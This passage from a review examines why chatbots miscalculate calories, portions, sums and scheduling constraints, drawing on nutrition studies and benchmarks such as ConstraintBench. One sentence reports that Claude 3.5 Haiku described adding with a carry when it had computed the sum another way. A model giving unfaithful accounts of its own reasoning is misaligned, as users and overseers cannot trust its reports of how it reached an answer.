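The order of writing also matters, because the software doesn't go back and change "60 g" of oats once it has written it. Later portions can make up for an early one only if the model works out how much energy is still missing, and by the end there may be little room to add it. This plan, for example, would need four or five bananas instead of two. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in scheduling and packing problems, where models commit to poor early decisions because they have no reliable way to keep track of the problem and back up.

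### Recalling a food's energy

Models reproduce food values from their training data fairly well. *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* (Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu, 2026) tested seven downloadable models on 168 foods. The median error in energy per 100 g ranged from 9% to 21% across models.

The models had more trouble applying those values to a portion. Riccio and colleagues asked them for the energy in each food at nine weights, from a quarter of a typical amount to four times that amount. An estimate should double when the weight doubles, and for three models it nearly did. For the other four, doubling the weight raised the estimate by only 46% to 63%. These four models' estimates were too high by 10% or less on average at the typical amount, but 47% to 130% too high at a quarter of it and 20% to 34% too low at four times it.

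A test that used only typical portions would miss this problem almost entirely. The wording of the request also affects how severe the problem is. When the researchers removed the food-logging instructions and asked only for the number of kilocalories, six of the seven models scaled badly, including one that had been nearly perfect with the instructions.

The models err mostly in the multiplication. When the prompt included the energy per 100 g, three of the four poor models scaled it almost correctly. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 23% of the time. In 28% of its answers, it gave the 100 g figure unchanged as the energy of the portion.

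Riccio and colleagues tested whether a model sometimes multiplies and at other times recalls a typical serving by measuring the probability of every number it could have written. The probability rarely split between those two answers. In the four models that performed poorly, it was mostly concentrated around a single value between them, so averaging several answers from the same model wouldn't remove the error.

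In a meal plan, this error would work against the people with the most unusual targets. Someone on a strict diet, whose portions are small, would get less energy than the plan shows, and an athlete with large portions would get more. The study didn't include commercial models, though, and it tested one food at a time.

A simple remedy is to have the model give the energy per 100 g and ordinary code multiply it by the weight. At the smallest and largest portions, this reduced the four models' typical error from a factor of 1.47 to 2.43 down to a factor of 1.20 to 1.38. That is still a large error for a single food, although errors in different foods partly cancel in a day's total.

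### Whether a database helps

*Open-KNEAD* (Coburn, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested replacing remembered values with a food database. The task was estimating the energy in photographed meals, which is different from writing a plan. In the direct method, the model looks at the photograph and writes the meal's total energy. In the database method, the model lists the foods and estimates their weights, software finds matching entries in a USDA database, and code calculates the total. Earlier work had found that such lookups substantially improved the estimates of 2023 models.

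These are the results for one version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, with the model choosing among the matching entries.

| Meals | Average error, direct (kcal) | Average error, database (kcal) | Direct estimates off by over 100 kcal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 122 | 111 | 39% |
| Chinese | 155 | 184 | 61% |
| Australian | 164 | 187 | 60% |

The database made estimates slightly more accurate for US meals and less accurate elsewhere. Coburn and colleagues also tested their own version of the database method with five models on all three sets of meals. Before any correction for hidden ingredients, estimating energy directly gave a smaller average error than the database method in 12 of the 15 comparisons.

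One explanation for the inaccurate calorie estimates is that errors multiply. Each food's estimated weight is uncertain, and the lookup then multiplies it by an energy value that may belong to a slightly different food, especially when a US database is used for Chinese or Australian dishes. Some ingredients also aren't visible in a photograph. In one Chinese meal, the visible foods came to 378 kcal, but the true total was 727. When the model added the oil such a dish usually contains, its estimate rose to 706. However, the same step nearly doubled the average error on US meals, from 110 to 210 kcal.

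A planner avoids much of this because it chooses the weights and can list the oil. But it probably still holds that a database entry is an improvement only if it describes the right food. Coburn and colleagues favour the database anyway, because a dietitian can trace every figure to an entry, which isn't possible with a direct estimate.

### Addition inside the model

A language model writes the first digit of a sum first, even though that digit can depend on a carry that starts in the units. People learn in school to add from the right, so they work out each carry before they need it.

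*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) cites work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, which found that the model adds numbers using two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the answer is somewhere near 92. The other finds the exact last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described adding the units and carrying the 1. A model's explanation of a sum is therefore poor evidence of how it reached the sum, and no evidence that the sum is right.

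Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues found separate groups of internal units for the hundreds, tens and units digits in several open models. In one example, while a model was calculating 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its units-digit group with that group's activity during another sum, 261 + 512 = 773. The answer became 573, with only the last digit changed. On sums without carries, this kind of swap changed the units digit as intended in 51% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 24% in the larger Llama 3 70B, so the groups explain only part of the calculation.

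The method fails on some carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one column to the right when they write a digit. When adding two numbers, this shortcut fails only if that column adds up to exactly 9. In 147 + 255, for example, the tens add up to 9, and a carry from the units raises them to 10. If models used this shortcut and guessed whenever the column added up to 9, they would get the first digit right about 97.4% of the time. Gemma 7B got it right 97.1% of the time and Mistral 7B 94.6%.

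When a sum has more numbers, the carries get larger and more columns are uncertain. The predicted accuracy for the first digit falls to 88% with four numbers, and the same formula gives 77% with six. Suppose six foods in a day supply 380, 240, 560, 520, 180 and 110 kcal. The hundreds digits add up to 17, and with six numbers the tens and ones can carry anything from 0 to 5 into the hundreds, so from the hundreds alone the total could begin with 1 or 2. The total is 1,990, but if the model writes a 2 first, its answer will be wrong whatever digits follow.

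This account is based on small models from 2023 and 2024 and may be incomplete even for such models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that problems with long chains of carries were among the easiest in its tests, with 97% to 100% answered correctly.

Larger models also make mistakes in addition. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits and writing just the answer. Most made some errors by the time the numbers reached 20 digits. The errors usually came from carrying incorrectly around a column that added up to 9 or 10, or from misaligning the two numbers. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did far better. Its remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result.

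Newer models have since replaced these, and meal plans don't have 20-digit totals. Adding a long list of short numbers is a closer comparison. In *ASTRA* (2026), which concerns questions about tables, two systems found the right 14 numbers, whose sum was about 51,596. One system wrote 48,154. The other wrote 47,596, which has the correct last three digits but is 4,000 too low. We would expect this error from a model that handles the final digits better than the leading ones, though a single example can't establish the cause. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) puts such failures in a separate category, "aggregation mistakes", in which every individual answer is right but the combined answer is wrong.

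### Written reasoning as working memory

The model runs the same number of layers for each token, whether the sum has two numbers or twenty. If it writes out its steps, it gets more passes through the layers, and every intermediate result stays in the text, where later passes can use it. The six-food sum becomes five additions of two numbers each, starting with 380 + 240 = 620 and 620 + 560 = 1,180, and continuing through 1,700 and 1,880 to 1,990.

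Many current chatbots write reasoning of this kind, called *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning in a single pass.

Step-by-step reasoning also helped with portions. When Riccio and colleagues told their four worst models to think step by step, nearly every answer stated the energy per 100 g or per gram before the result. Doubling the weight then raised the estimates by 89% to 106%, compared with 22% to 66% when the same models answered directly. Multiplying in code was still more accurate.

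Reasoning also lets the model make mistakes and correct them before it writes the plan the user will see. For example, it can draft a day of meals, add up 1,723 kcal, try a larger portion of oats and add again. The final plan doesn't have to keep the draft's early choices.

The running total can still go wrong. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly listed nine numbers to add but counted one 48 twice, so its running total reached 608 even though the whole list added up to 592. In other cases the model left a number out. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) describes copying errors, such as a running total of 10 that becomes 20 on the next line, and the mistake carries through to every later line.

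The amount of arithmetic grows with the number of items in the plan. A week with six foods a day has 42 portions. To check energy, protein and cost for each day, the model has to do 126 multiplications and 105 additions. If each of these 231 steps is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the whole check is right 79% of the time. If each step is right 99% of the time, the whole check is right 10% of the time.

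With ten possible portion sizes for each of six foods, a one-day meal plan has a million possible versions. A language model can test only a small number of them in written reasoning, since each one it tries adds to the work. A solver can rule out most of them without checking each one.

### Counting words

A word limit is about the simplest numeric constraint. It requires no food data or prices, and each word adds exactly one to the total. The model still has to keep count, and writing token by token doesn't do that automatically. Even counting the steps wouldn't give the number of words, because some words take several tokens.

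LIFEBench tests whether language models can write to a requested length in English and Chinese. It combines 360 writing tasks with three kinds of length instruction and ten target lengths, for a total of 10,800 requests (*Length Value Model*, 2026). The targets range from 16 to 8,192, and the instructions ask for a length equal to, at most or at least the target (*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, 2025).

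Instructions to write "at most", "at least" or "equal to" a given length are far from equally hard. A one-word answer satisfies every "at most" request and a long enough answer satisfies every "at least" request, but "equal to" allows only one length. A score averaged over all three could therefore hide a model's inability to count. Scores also depend on the unit of length. *Length Value Model* measures length in tokens instead of words or characters, and warns that its scores aren't comparable with the original scores.

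*Plan-and-Write* (2025) has the model count the words as it writes them, then write the text again without the counts. It reports that this controls length better than ordinary prompts do. The count is a running sum in which each word adds one. The amount of extra text also grows with the number of items, since the model writes everything roughly twice.

### Blocking tokens that break a rule

The software that picks the tokens can enforce some rules itself instead of relying on the model's predictions to meet them. In *constrained decoding*, it blocks every token that would break a required format and picks from the rest.

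The format is often JSON, a notation for data with named fields, and a *schema* lists the fields and says what each may contain. If the schema says that "calories" must be a whole number, the model can't write "about 400", because the software blocks the word "about". *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) says that this blocking guarantees output that fits the schema, but *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) found that the output often doesn't fit, even with room for 4,096 tokens. The software can allow one valid step after another, such as opening a new list inside the last one, without the output ever being complete. The paper's solution is to track how far the text is from a valid ending.

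A schema can also limit the value of a number. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the example of an answer that must be a whole number from 0 to 9,999,999,999. A meal planner's schema could cap the cost of each meal at $100, but three meals could still cost $300 in total. JSON Schema, the standard language for these rules, has no rule for the sum of several fields. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) converts schemas into grammars for a decoder to follow, but it converts only their structure, meaning how the fields branch and nest.

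Adding a "total cost" field with a maximum of 100 can hide the fact that a plan is over budget. If the items come to $118, the software blocks "118" and the model has to print a number no higher than 100, so the user loses the only sign of the overspend. The output would still pass a format test such as *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), which checks whether constrained decoding produces JSON that complies with a schema.

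A decoder with a price list could do better by tracking the remaining budget. Suppose a caterer sells trays for $18, $27 and $40, and a customer has $100. The decoder starts a counter at 100 and subtracts the price of each tray the model adds to the order. Before each choice, it blocks any tray that costs more than the amount left. After two $40 trays, $20 is left, so the model can only add an $18 tray or end the order. The counter has only 101 possible values, and the order can't go over budget.

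Now suppose the caterer delivers only orders of $95 or more. The model might choose a $40 tray and then a $27 tray, for a total of $67, which is well within the budget. Adding an $18 tray would bring the order to $85, and adding a second $27 tray instead would bring it to $94. Neither choice leaves enough money for another tray, so the order can no longer reach $95. Choosing the first $27 tray was the mistake, but the amount left in the budget at that point did not reveal it.

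To prevent this, the decoder must check whether each running total can still lead to a valid final total. It can compute this in advance by working backwards. Any total from $95 to $100 is a valid final total. A lower total is viable if adding one of the three prices gives a valid or viable total. Working down from $94 to $0 completes a table of 101 yes-or-no entries. The entry for $80 is yes, because an $18 tray brings the total to $98, and the entry for $67 is no. After one $40 tray, the decoder therefore blocks the $27 tray, which would bring the total to $67, and allows the other two.

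As constraints are added, the table grows quickly and the decoder ends up doing the work of a solver. Tracking cost up to $100, protein up to 70 g and energy up to 2,000 kcal, all in whole numbers, would require about 14 million entries.

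## How close meal plans written by chatbots come to their targets

In most tests, chatbots' meal plans contain fewer calories than the user asked for, often several hundred fewer a day. The error varies between chatbots and between attempts, and some studies report much better results. The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things.

### Five weeks of meals at three calorie levels

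In *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, Dobrowolski (2026) describes asking three chatbots in May 2026 for a 35-day meal plan at 2,000 kcal a day, then for others at 2,500 and 3,000. The chatbots were ChatGPT running GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Microsoft 365 Copilot running GPT-5. He tried to reproduce what an ordinary user in Poland would get by using free accounts and writing in Polish. He also asked for the weight of every product, compliance with Polish nutrition standards for people aged 19 to 30, and a cost of about 110 złoty a week.

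Some chatbots stopped after a few days or left out weights, so Dobrowolski sent up to four follow-up messages asking for what was missing. A dietitian settled any remaining doubts about the food. Dieta 6.0, a professional program with Polish food tables, then calculated the nutrients for each of the 315 days.

| Target (kcal) | Chatbot | Average day (kcal) | Shortfall (kcal) | Days within 10% of target |
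|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | ChatGPT | 1,711 | 289 | 25.7% |
| 2,000 | Gemini | 1,540 | 460 | 0% |
| 2,000 | Copilot | 1,699 | 301 | 28.6% |
| 2,500 | ChatGPT | 2,152 | 348 | 34.3% |
| 2,500 | Gemini | 1,965 | 535 | 5.7% |
| 2,500 | Copilot | 2,216 | 284 | 31.4% |
| 3,000 | ChatGPT | 2,522 | 478 | 22.9% |
| 3,000 | Gemini | 2,629 | 371 | 37.1% |
| 3,000 | Copilot | 2,454 | 546 | 17.1% |

(The averages are medians for Copilot and for Gemini at 2,000 kcal, and means for the rest.)

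All nine plans fell 11% to 23% short of the target, and fewer than a quarter of the days were within 10% of it. Dietitians often plan weight loss by cutting about 500 kcal a day, and someone of normal weight who followed Gemini's 2,500 kcal plan exactly would unknowingly be on that kind of diet.

Most of the misses come from a consistent bias. The daily totals in ChatGPT's 2,000 kcal plan had a standard deviation of 169 kcal. If every portion were 17% larger, the average would be right and about 69% of days would fall within 10% of the target, assuming the totals are normally distributed. The plan does worse when judged by weekly averages, because averaging evens out the variation that brings some days close to the target but leaves the bias. If the days are independent, only about 8% of weekly averages would come within 10% of the target.

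Gemini's portions would have needed to be about 30% larger at 2,000 kcal and 14% larger at 3,000 kcal, so a user can't correct every chatbot's plans by adding 17% to the portions.

The plans did worse on vitamin D, with none of the 315 days reaching the Polish standard of 15 µg. The nine plans averaged roughly 2.5 to 4 µg a day. The shortfall is partly due to the target, since people get most of their vitamin D from sunlight, and Dobrowolski notes that experts recommend supplements in Poland for that reason. But the request included compliance with the standards, and a planner that checked its totals could have warned the user that the food wouldn't meet this one.

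ChatGPT and Copilot did reasonably well on most other vitamins and minerals. Gemini's 2,000 kcal plan had too little folate on 63% of days and too little calcium on 57%. Its 3,000 kcal plan had far fewer such gaps, as one would expect with much more food. The paper doesn't report whether any of the plans stayed within 110 złoty.

### Other tests with a calorie target

In *Large Language Models as Clinical Nutrition Decision Tools*, Karakas, Calik and colleagues (2026) asked six versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for three days of meals at 1,800 kcal for people with type 2 diabetes. They sent each version a single request and recalculated the meals in BeBiS, a nutrition program widely used in Turkey.

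| Version | Average day (kcal) | Difference from 1,800 kcal |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 Instant | 1,617 | −10% |
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 1,572 | −13% |
| ChatGPT-5 Auto | 1,567 | −13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,466 | −19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,413 | −22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,973 | +10% |

A dietitian's plan for the same target came to 1,809 kcal in the same software, so the target was reachable. Claude was the only chatbot to give too much food. ChatGPT-5 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, came no closer than ChatGPT-5 Instant, which replies quickly. The test covered only three days from each, and individual days varied by almost 200 kcal, so it was too small to detect a modest benefit from reasoning.

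Some earlier results were better. Dobrowolski cites a 2025 study by Aslan and Sozlu in which one-day plans came close to their targets, and another by Kaçar and colleagues in which 70% of ChatGPT's ten-day plans and 50% of Copilot's were within 10% of the target, but only 20% of Gemini's were. Dobrowolski suggests that the one-day study might have found errors if its plans had been longer. A model writing 35 days of meals has less room to work out each one, but the three-day diabetes plans also fell short, so length can't be the whole explanation.

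### NutriGen's much smaller errors

In *NutriGen*, Khamesian, Arefeen and colleagues (2025) reported smaller errors for some models. They simulated ten users with different eating histories and calorie targets, and asked ten language models for three one-day meal plans per user. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, missed the calorie targets by 1.55% on average, and GPT-3.5 Turbo missed them by 3.68%. Both are older and weaker than the models Dobrowolski tested. GPT-4o, a stronger model than either, missed by 13.47%.

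The example prompt in Khamesian and colleagues' paper lists foods such as garden pizza and a chocolate milkshake with the number of servings, and gives daily totals for calories, protein and sugar. It gives no energy value for any single food, so supplied values don't seem to explain how close the plans came to their targets. Khamesian and colleagues leave looking up values in the USDA food database to future work. The models therefore had to rely on memory and their own arithmetic, and Riccio and colleagues found Llama 3.1 8B poor at scaling energy to a portion.

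The percentages more likely compare the target with the total the model printed, since the caption of the chart for this comparison calls the totals "predicted by different models". If so, the test is easy to pass, because a printed total tends to be close to the requested number whatever the food contains.

Khamesian and colleagues also report a separate comparison with USDA values, in which the errors of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro differ by exactly 50 or 100 kcal for three simulated users. For the second user, GPT-3.5 Turbo was off by 73.59 kcal and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 173.59. For the third, the errors were 37.75 and 87.75, and for the fourth, 53.5 and 153.5. We would expect these gaps if the models printed round totals and the researchers subtracted them all from one fixed number per user. Looking up the different foods in each plan would hardly ever produce them.

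GPT-3.5 Turbo's ten errors in the USDA comparison average 54.16 kcal, exactly the same as its reported average miss from the target. Its database check therefore doesn't look independent of the target, but the two figures don't match for every model, so it isn't clear what happened.

The scoring has some smaller problems too. It averages a user's three plans before comparing them with the target, so a plan that overshoots can cancel out one that falls short. Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate model, returned no plan for one user. DeepSeek V3's error is listed as 10.45% in the abstract but 4.85% in the results table.

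None of this proves that the food in the NutriGen plans was wrong. But the 1.55% isn't evidence against Dobrowolski's figures, because he measured the food.

The calorie total a chatbot prints for a meal plan can differ widely from the calories in the food it lists. In *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility*, Çalık, Demiray and colleagues (2026) compared the two figures in 216 daily menus for women with polycystic ovary syndrome. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash printed totals that were 531 kcal too high, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 printed totals that were 184 kcal too low. In *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning*, printed calories were within 10% of database values in 12% to 42% of plans, depending on the model.

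### Comparisons with dietitians

Several studies gave the chatbot no calorie target and compared its plan with a dietitian's. Their results are harder to interpret, because the chatbot has to choose a target as well as meet it.

*Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal, 2026) compared meal plans from five chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.1, with a dietitian's. The researchers wrote prompts as four 15-year-olds might, two of them overweight and two obese. In one prompt, a boy gives his height and weight and asks for a three-day weight-loss plan with portions in grams or millilitres. Over 60 days of meals, the chatbots' plans averaged 695 kcal less than the dietitian's.

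This is the largest gap in any of these studies, and much of it may come from the choice of calorie target rather than from arithmetic. The dietitian followed guidelines for growing children and cut 500 kcal a day for the obese teenagers but nothing for the overweight ones. If an overweight teenager asked to lose weight and a chatbot applied an ordinary 500 kcal cut, its plan would come out 500 kcal below the dietitian's even with perfect arithmetic. The dietitian's choice is probably better for a 15-year-old, and a chatbot that puts growing teenagers on strict diets is worrying, but giving it a calculator wouldn't correct the target.

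The type of diet also affects the result. Ozlu Karahan and Kenger (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o for Weight Management*, invented 18 overweight or obese 20-year-olds and asked ChatGPT-4o for three weight-loss menus for each: a general menu, a ketogenic menu (very low in carbohydrate and high in fat) and an intermittent-fasting menu with all meals between noon and 8 p.m. The authors, both dietitians, wrote their own menus for the same people at 500 kcal below each person's estimated needs.

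| Diet | ChatGPT-4o (kcal) | Dietitians (kcal) |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1,797 | 2,084 |
| Ketogenic | 2,180 | 2,072 |
| Intermittent fasting | 1,811 | 2,084 |

The dietitians changed the foods between diets but kept the energy nearly constant. ChatGPT's menus had about 380 kcal more when the diet was ketogenic, although the people and their goal were the same. In the sample menus, bacon, cheese, avocado and larger portions of chicken and salmon replaced bread, rice and fruit. ChatGPT seems to have picked foods and portions that suited the name of the diet, without controlling the total energy.

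Ozlu Karahan and Kenger repeated every request twice over the next few months. The average intermittent-fasting menu fell from 1,811 kcal in August to 1,397 in December, and the average ketogenic menu fell from 2,180 in August to 1,762 in November. The general menus stayed about the same. OpenAI may have changed the model in between, but either way, a user who repeated a fasting or ketogenic request could get a very different diet.

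Updates can't explain all such changes. Bolat Yilmaz, Kenger and colleagues (2025), in *Guideline Compliance of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Diet Plans After Bariatric Surgery*, collected 360 one-day menus from ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Grok-3 for the liquid, puréed and solid stages of recovery from weight-loss surgery. DeepSeek's menus averaged at least the recommended 60 g of protein a day in the puréed and solid stages, but not in the liquid stage. Grok's menus averaged less than 60 g at every stage.

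Bolat Yilmaz and colleagues later ran the requests for three of the simulated patients two more times. Grok's liquid menu for one patient had 214 kcal the first time, then 822 and 1,321. Grok produced the last two menus on the same day, so most of the 499 kcal difference between them is presumably due to chance. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, and it was one of the more extreme ones.

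The main study on the other side is *Bridging Gaps in Cancer Care* (Logan, Sadhu and colleagues, 2025), which is about breast cancer. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 a set of 31 requests for a one-day meal plan and grocery list, varying details such as the budget, cuisine and stage of disease. Four cancer dietitians answered seven of the same requests. Overall, calories and macronutrients (protein, fat and carbohydrate) did not differ significantly between the chatbots' plans and the dietitians', but fat did in the plans for $100 a day and protein did in those for $10 a day.

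Each chatbot received each of the seven requests only once. A statistical test can easily miss a real difference in so small a sample, so "not significant" doesn't mean that the plans were equally good. The calorie standard was also loose, since any plan from 1,600 to 2,200 kcal passed, a tolerance of about 16% either side of 1,900.

Even so, the dietitians met the calorie standard more often. The comparison favoured them, because Logan and colleagues averaged the four dietitians' plans for each request, and an average is less likely to fall outside the range than a single plan. The chatbots did better on the recommended shares of fat and carbohydrate. Both groups often exceeded the recommended share of fat, so a dietitian's plan can't be assumed to be correct.

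Logan and colleagues also say that both chatbots fit plans to a budget, and they describe itemized costs. Their method includes checking nutrients against a database, but not checking prices in a shop. As with NutriGen, a printed total under the budget is weak evidence that the plan meets it.

### How much the measurements can bear

Analysts who recalculate a plan have to interpret any unclear portions. A sample menu in Ozlu Karahan and Kenger's paper includes "1 serving of olive oil green salad". One tablespoon of oil has about 120 kcal, so assuming two tablespoons instead of one adds almost 7% to an 1,800 kcal day. When a plan listed "one bowl", Bilen and colleagues assumed a standard portion. Two dietitians judged the portions unclear in three of the six Gemini plans they reviewed for Çalık and colleagues.

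Food tables also differ, but they would have to be badly wrong to account for the shortfalls. ChatGPT's plans for a 2,000 kcal day fell short by an average of 289 kcal. If the Polish tables understated the calories in every food by 5%, correcting them would add only about 90 kcal a day.

These studies are not fully independent. Those on diabetes, adolescents and polycystic ovary syndrome share authors, as do those on weight management and stomach surgery. All five used the BeBiS software, so a habit in how these teams enter vague portions could affect several results at once. Dobrowolski's study is the most useful check, because he worked in another country with different software and still found shortfalls. BeBiS also doesn't make every plan appear to fall short, since Claude's diabetes plans came out above the target.

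Few of the studies repeated their requests enough to separate a chatbot's usual behaviour from one lucky or unlucky answer. Dobrowolski's 315 days come from only nine plans, and his statistical tests treat them as separate observations even though days in the same plan probably share the same patterns and portion sizes. The finding that all nine plans fell short is fairly convincing, but the ranking of the chatbots is less so, especially as Gemini was the worst of the three at 2,000 and 2,500 kcal and the best at 3,000.

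Using a dietitian's plan as the standard causes a different problem. In the weight-management study, the authors wrote the menus they compared with ChatGPT's. A dietitian with nutrition software can also adjust a menu until the total is right, while a chatbot without tools has to get the total right as it writes. The comparison is fair for a patient choosing between the two, but it doesn't show which has better information about food.

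### Why the plans usually fall short

When chatbots' meal plans miss their calorie targets, they usually provide too little, though some provide too much. ChatGPT and Gemini fell short in every test described here that recalculated meals against a stated calorie target. In *Dietary guidance for pregnant women using DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-4.0*, ChatGPT's nine plans were all 6% to 27% below the women's estimated energy needs, while DeepSeek's came closer and sometimes exceeded them. Claude exceeded the target in the diabetes study, and ChatGPT's ketogenic menus had more calories than the dietitians' menus.

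One possible cause is that the model misestimates the energy in the food it lists. If it counts a 450 kcal meal as 600 kcal, it will stop adding food too soon. Comparing the printed totals with the actual energy in the food supports this for two of the chatbots. Gemini's printed totals were too high, and its plans fall short of their targets. Claude's were too low, and its diabetes plans had too much food. ChatGPT doesn't fit, because its plans fell short even though its printed totals in that study were 118 kcal too low on average. However, the plans that fell short came from different versions of ChatGPT than the one in that study.

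Another possible explanation is that the model starts from ordinary portions and doesn't adjust them enough. When Dobrowolski raised the target by 1,000 kcal, the average energy in ChatGPT's plans rose by 811 kcal and in Copilot's by about 755. In the pregnancy study, ChatGPT's menu for a very active woman in early pregnancy provided 1,932 kcal, although she needed an estimated 2,628. That was slightly less than it gave a moderately active woman at the same stage. Ozlu Karahan and Kenger likewise found no significant difference in energy between menus for sedentary and active people. Riccio and colleagues measured similarly poor scaling for single foods. Gemini is again an exception, since its average in Dobrowolski's test rose by more than 1,000 kcal.

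Dobrowolski suggests that the plans fell short on calories because they lacked fat. Fat supplied only 20% to 30% of the energy in the nine plans, while Polish standards call for 30% to 40%, and the chatbots sometimes left out the fat used in cooking. Missing fat could explain the shortfall in ChatGPT's 2,000 kcal plan, since adding 32 g of oil a day would close the gap and raise fat from 23.5% of the energy to about 35%. Closing the gap in Gemini's 2,000 kcal plan with oil would raise fat to about 45%, so that plan must have lacked other food as well. Dobrowolski also reports that most of the plans did mention cooking fat, so its omission explains at most part of the shortfall.

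Missing fat doesn't explain the shortfalls in the other studies either. The adolescents' plans got 42% to 45% of their energy from fat and were short mainly of carbohydrate. Bilen and colleagues suspect that the models learned from the low-carbohydrate weight-loss diets that are common online. That is plausible for plans meant for weight loss, but Dobrowolski asked for a balanced diet for a person of normal weight, and his plans had the recommended share of carbohydrate. His weekly budget might have limited portions, but the diabetes plans had no budget and fell short by similar amounts.

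Checking a plan with a food table and code would catch a shortfall of 300 kcal, but it wouldn't count cooking oil that the plan never mentions. Dobrowolski used free accounts, Karakas and colleagues left the settings at their defaults, and the newest plans in these studies date from May 2026. The results show what a casual user was likely to get at the time. A stronger model with a food table and a calculator could do considerably better.

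## Allocation and scheduling problems answered without a solver

When a chatbot's meal plan falls 300 kcal short, the cause may be a wrong food value, a wrong sum or a poor choice of portions. Allocation and scheduling problems rule out the first cause, because the prompt can include every number the model needs, such as each worker's wage, each machine's capacity and each delivery's deadline. The checker can also test each constraint exactly, because it doesn't need a food table. The remaining errors come from misreading the problem, getting the arithmetic wrong or failing to find a workable combination of choices.

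### Two hundred business problems

In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) at the company Haladir gave six language models 200 allocation and scheduling problems, 20 in each of ten areas of business planning. An AI agent wrote the scenarios, and the researchers kept only those for which Gurobi, a commercial solver, found a proven optimum. Every problem therefore has a feasible answer.

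Each model received the problem once and returned one answer in a fixed format, without code, a solver or feedback. Most of the models could use up to 55,000 reasoning tokens before answering. A program then checked every constraint and recomputed the cost, profit or other objective. An answer that violated any constraint was infeasible. A feasible answer counted as optimal if its objective value was within 0.1% of the value found by the solver Gurobi.

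| Model | Feasible | Feasible and optimal | Average quality of feasible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 21.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 12.5% | 94.0% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 8.5% | 89.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 21.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 8.5% | 94.8% |

Small differences in feasibility mean little here, since the top two models are only two problems apart. Claude Opus 4.6 also gave no usable answer to 13 problems, probably because its reasoning used up the token limit. About 52% of the answers it did give were feasible.

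The last column shows how close the feasible answers came to the optimum, so a plan that costs 5% more than necessary scores 95%. These scores make the results look better than they are because they leave out every infeasible answer and have no baseline. If the worst feasible plan for a problem costs only 10% more than the best, any feasible answer scores at least 90%.

Results varied far more between areas than between models. The table below averages all six models, and the last column gives the median distance from the optimum among feasible answers.

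| Area | What the model decides | Feasible | Feasible and optimal | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | Which sites to open and whom each serves | 85.0% | 0% | 9.41% |
| Production mix | How many units of each product to make | 83.3% | 56.7% | 0.03% |
| Order fulfilment | Which source supplies each order | 79.2% | 10.8% | 1.16% |
| Job shop | When each step of each job runs, and on which machine | 76.7% | 34.2% | 1.32% |
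| Shift scheduling | Who works which shift | 70.8% | 42.5% | 0.00% |
| Portfolio | How much to invest in each asset | 66.7% | 10.0% | 1.11% |
| Vehicle routing | Which route each vehicle takes | 41.7% | 0% | 9.85% |
| Bin packing | Which bin each item goes in | 26.7% | 14.2% | 0.00% |
| Project planning | When each task starts and finishes | 8.3% | 2.5% | 4.35% |
| Crew assignment | How many hours each worker spends on each task | 0.8% | 0% | 7.04% |

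The averages cover some large differences between models. In vehicle routing, OpenAI's three models produced feasible plans for 65% to 80% of problems, while the two Claude models and Gemini each did so for 10%.

### Why interacting constraints are harder

In the facility location problems, open sites must meet every customer's demand from within a maximum distance, and no site may exceed its capacity. Further rules may prevent two sites from both operating, or require one site to open if another does. Some problems also have a budget.

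In a small version with made-up figures, customers in the north need 90 units and customers in the south need 40. Delivery costs the same from every warehouse, so only the opening costs matter.

| Warehouse | Region it can reach | Capacity | Cost to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 100 | $20,000 |
| B | South | 60 | $40,000 |
| C | North | 100 | $30,000 |
| D | South | 60 | $25,000 |

Without further rules, the north and south are separate problems. A is the cheaper warehouse for the north and D for the south, so the company opens both for $45,000.

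Now suppose that A and D can't both operate and that the budget is $58,000. A planner that starts with A can't use D and has to open B, which brings the total to $60,000. Once the planner has chosen A, no choice in the south can fix this. Of the 16 possible combinations of open and closed warehouses, only C and D together meet all the rules, for $55,000. With 20 warehouses there would be over a million combinations.

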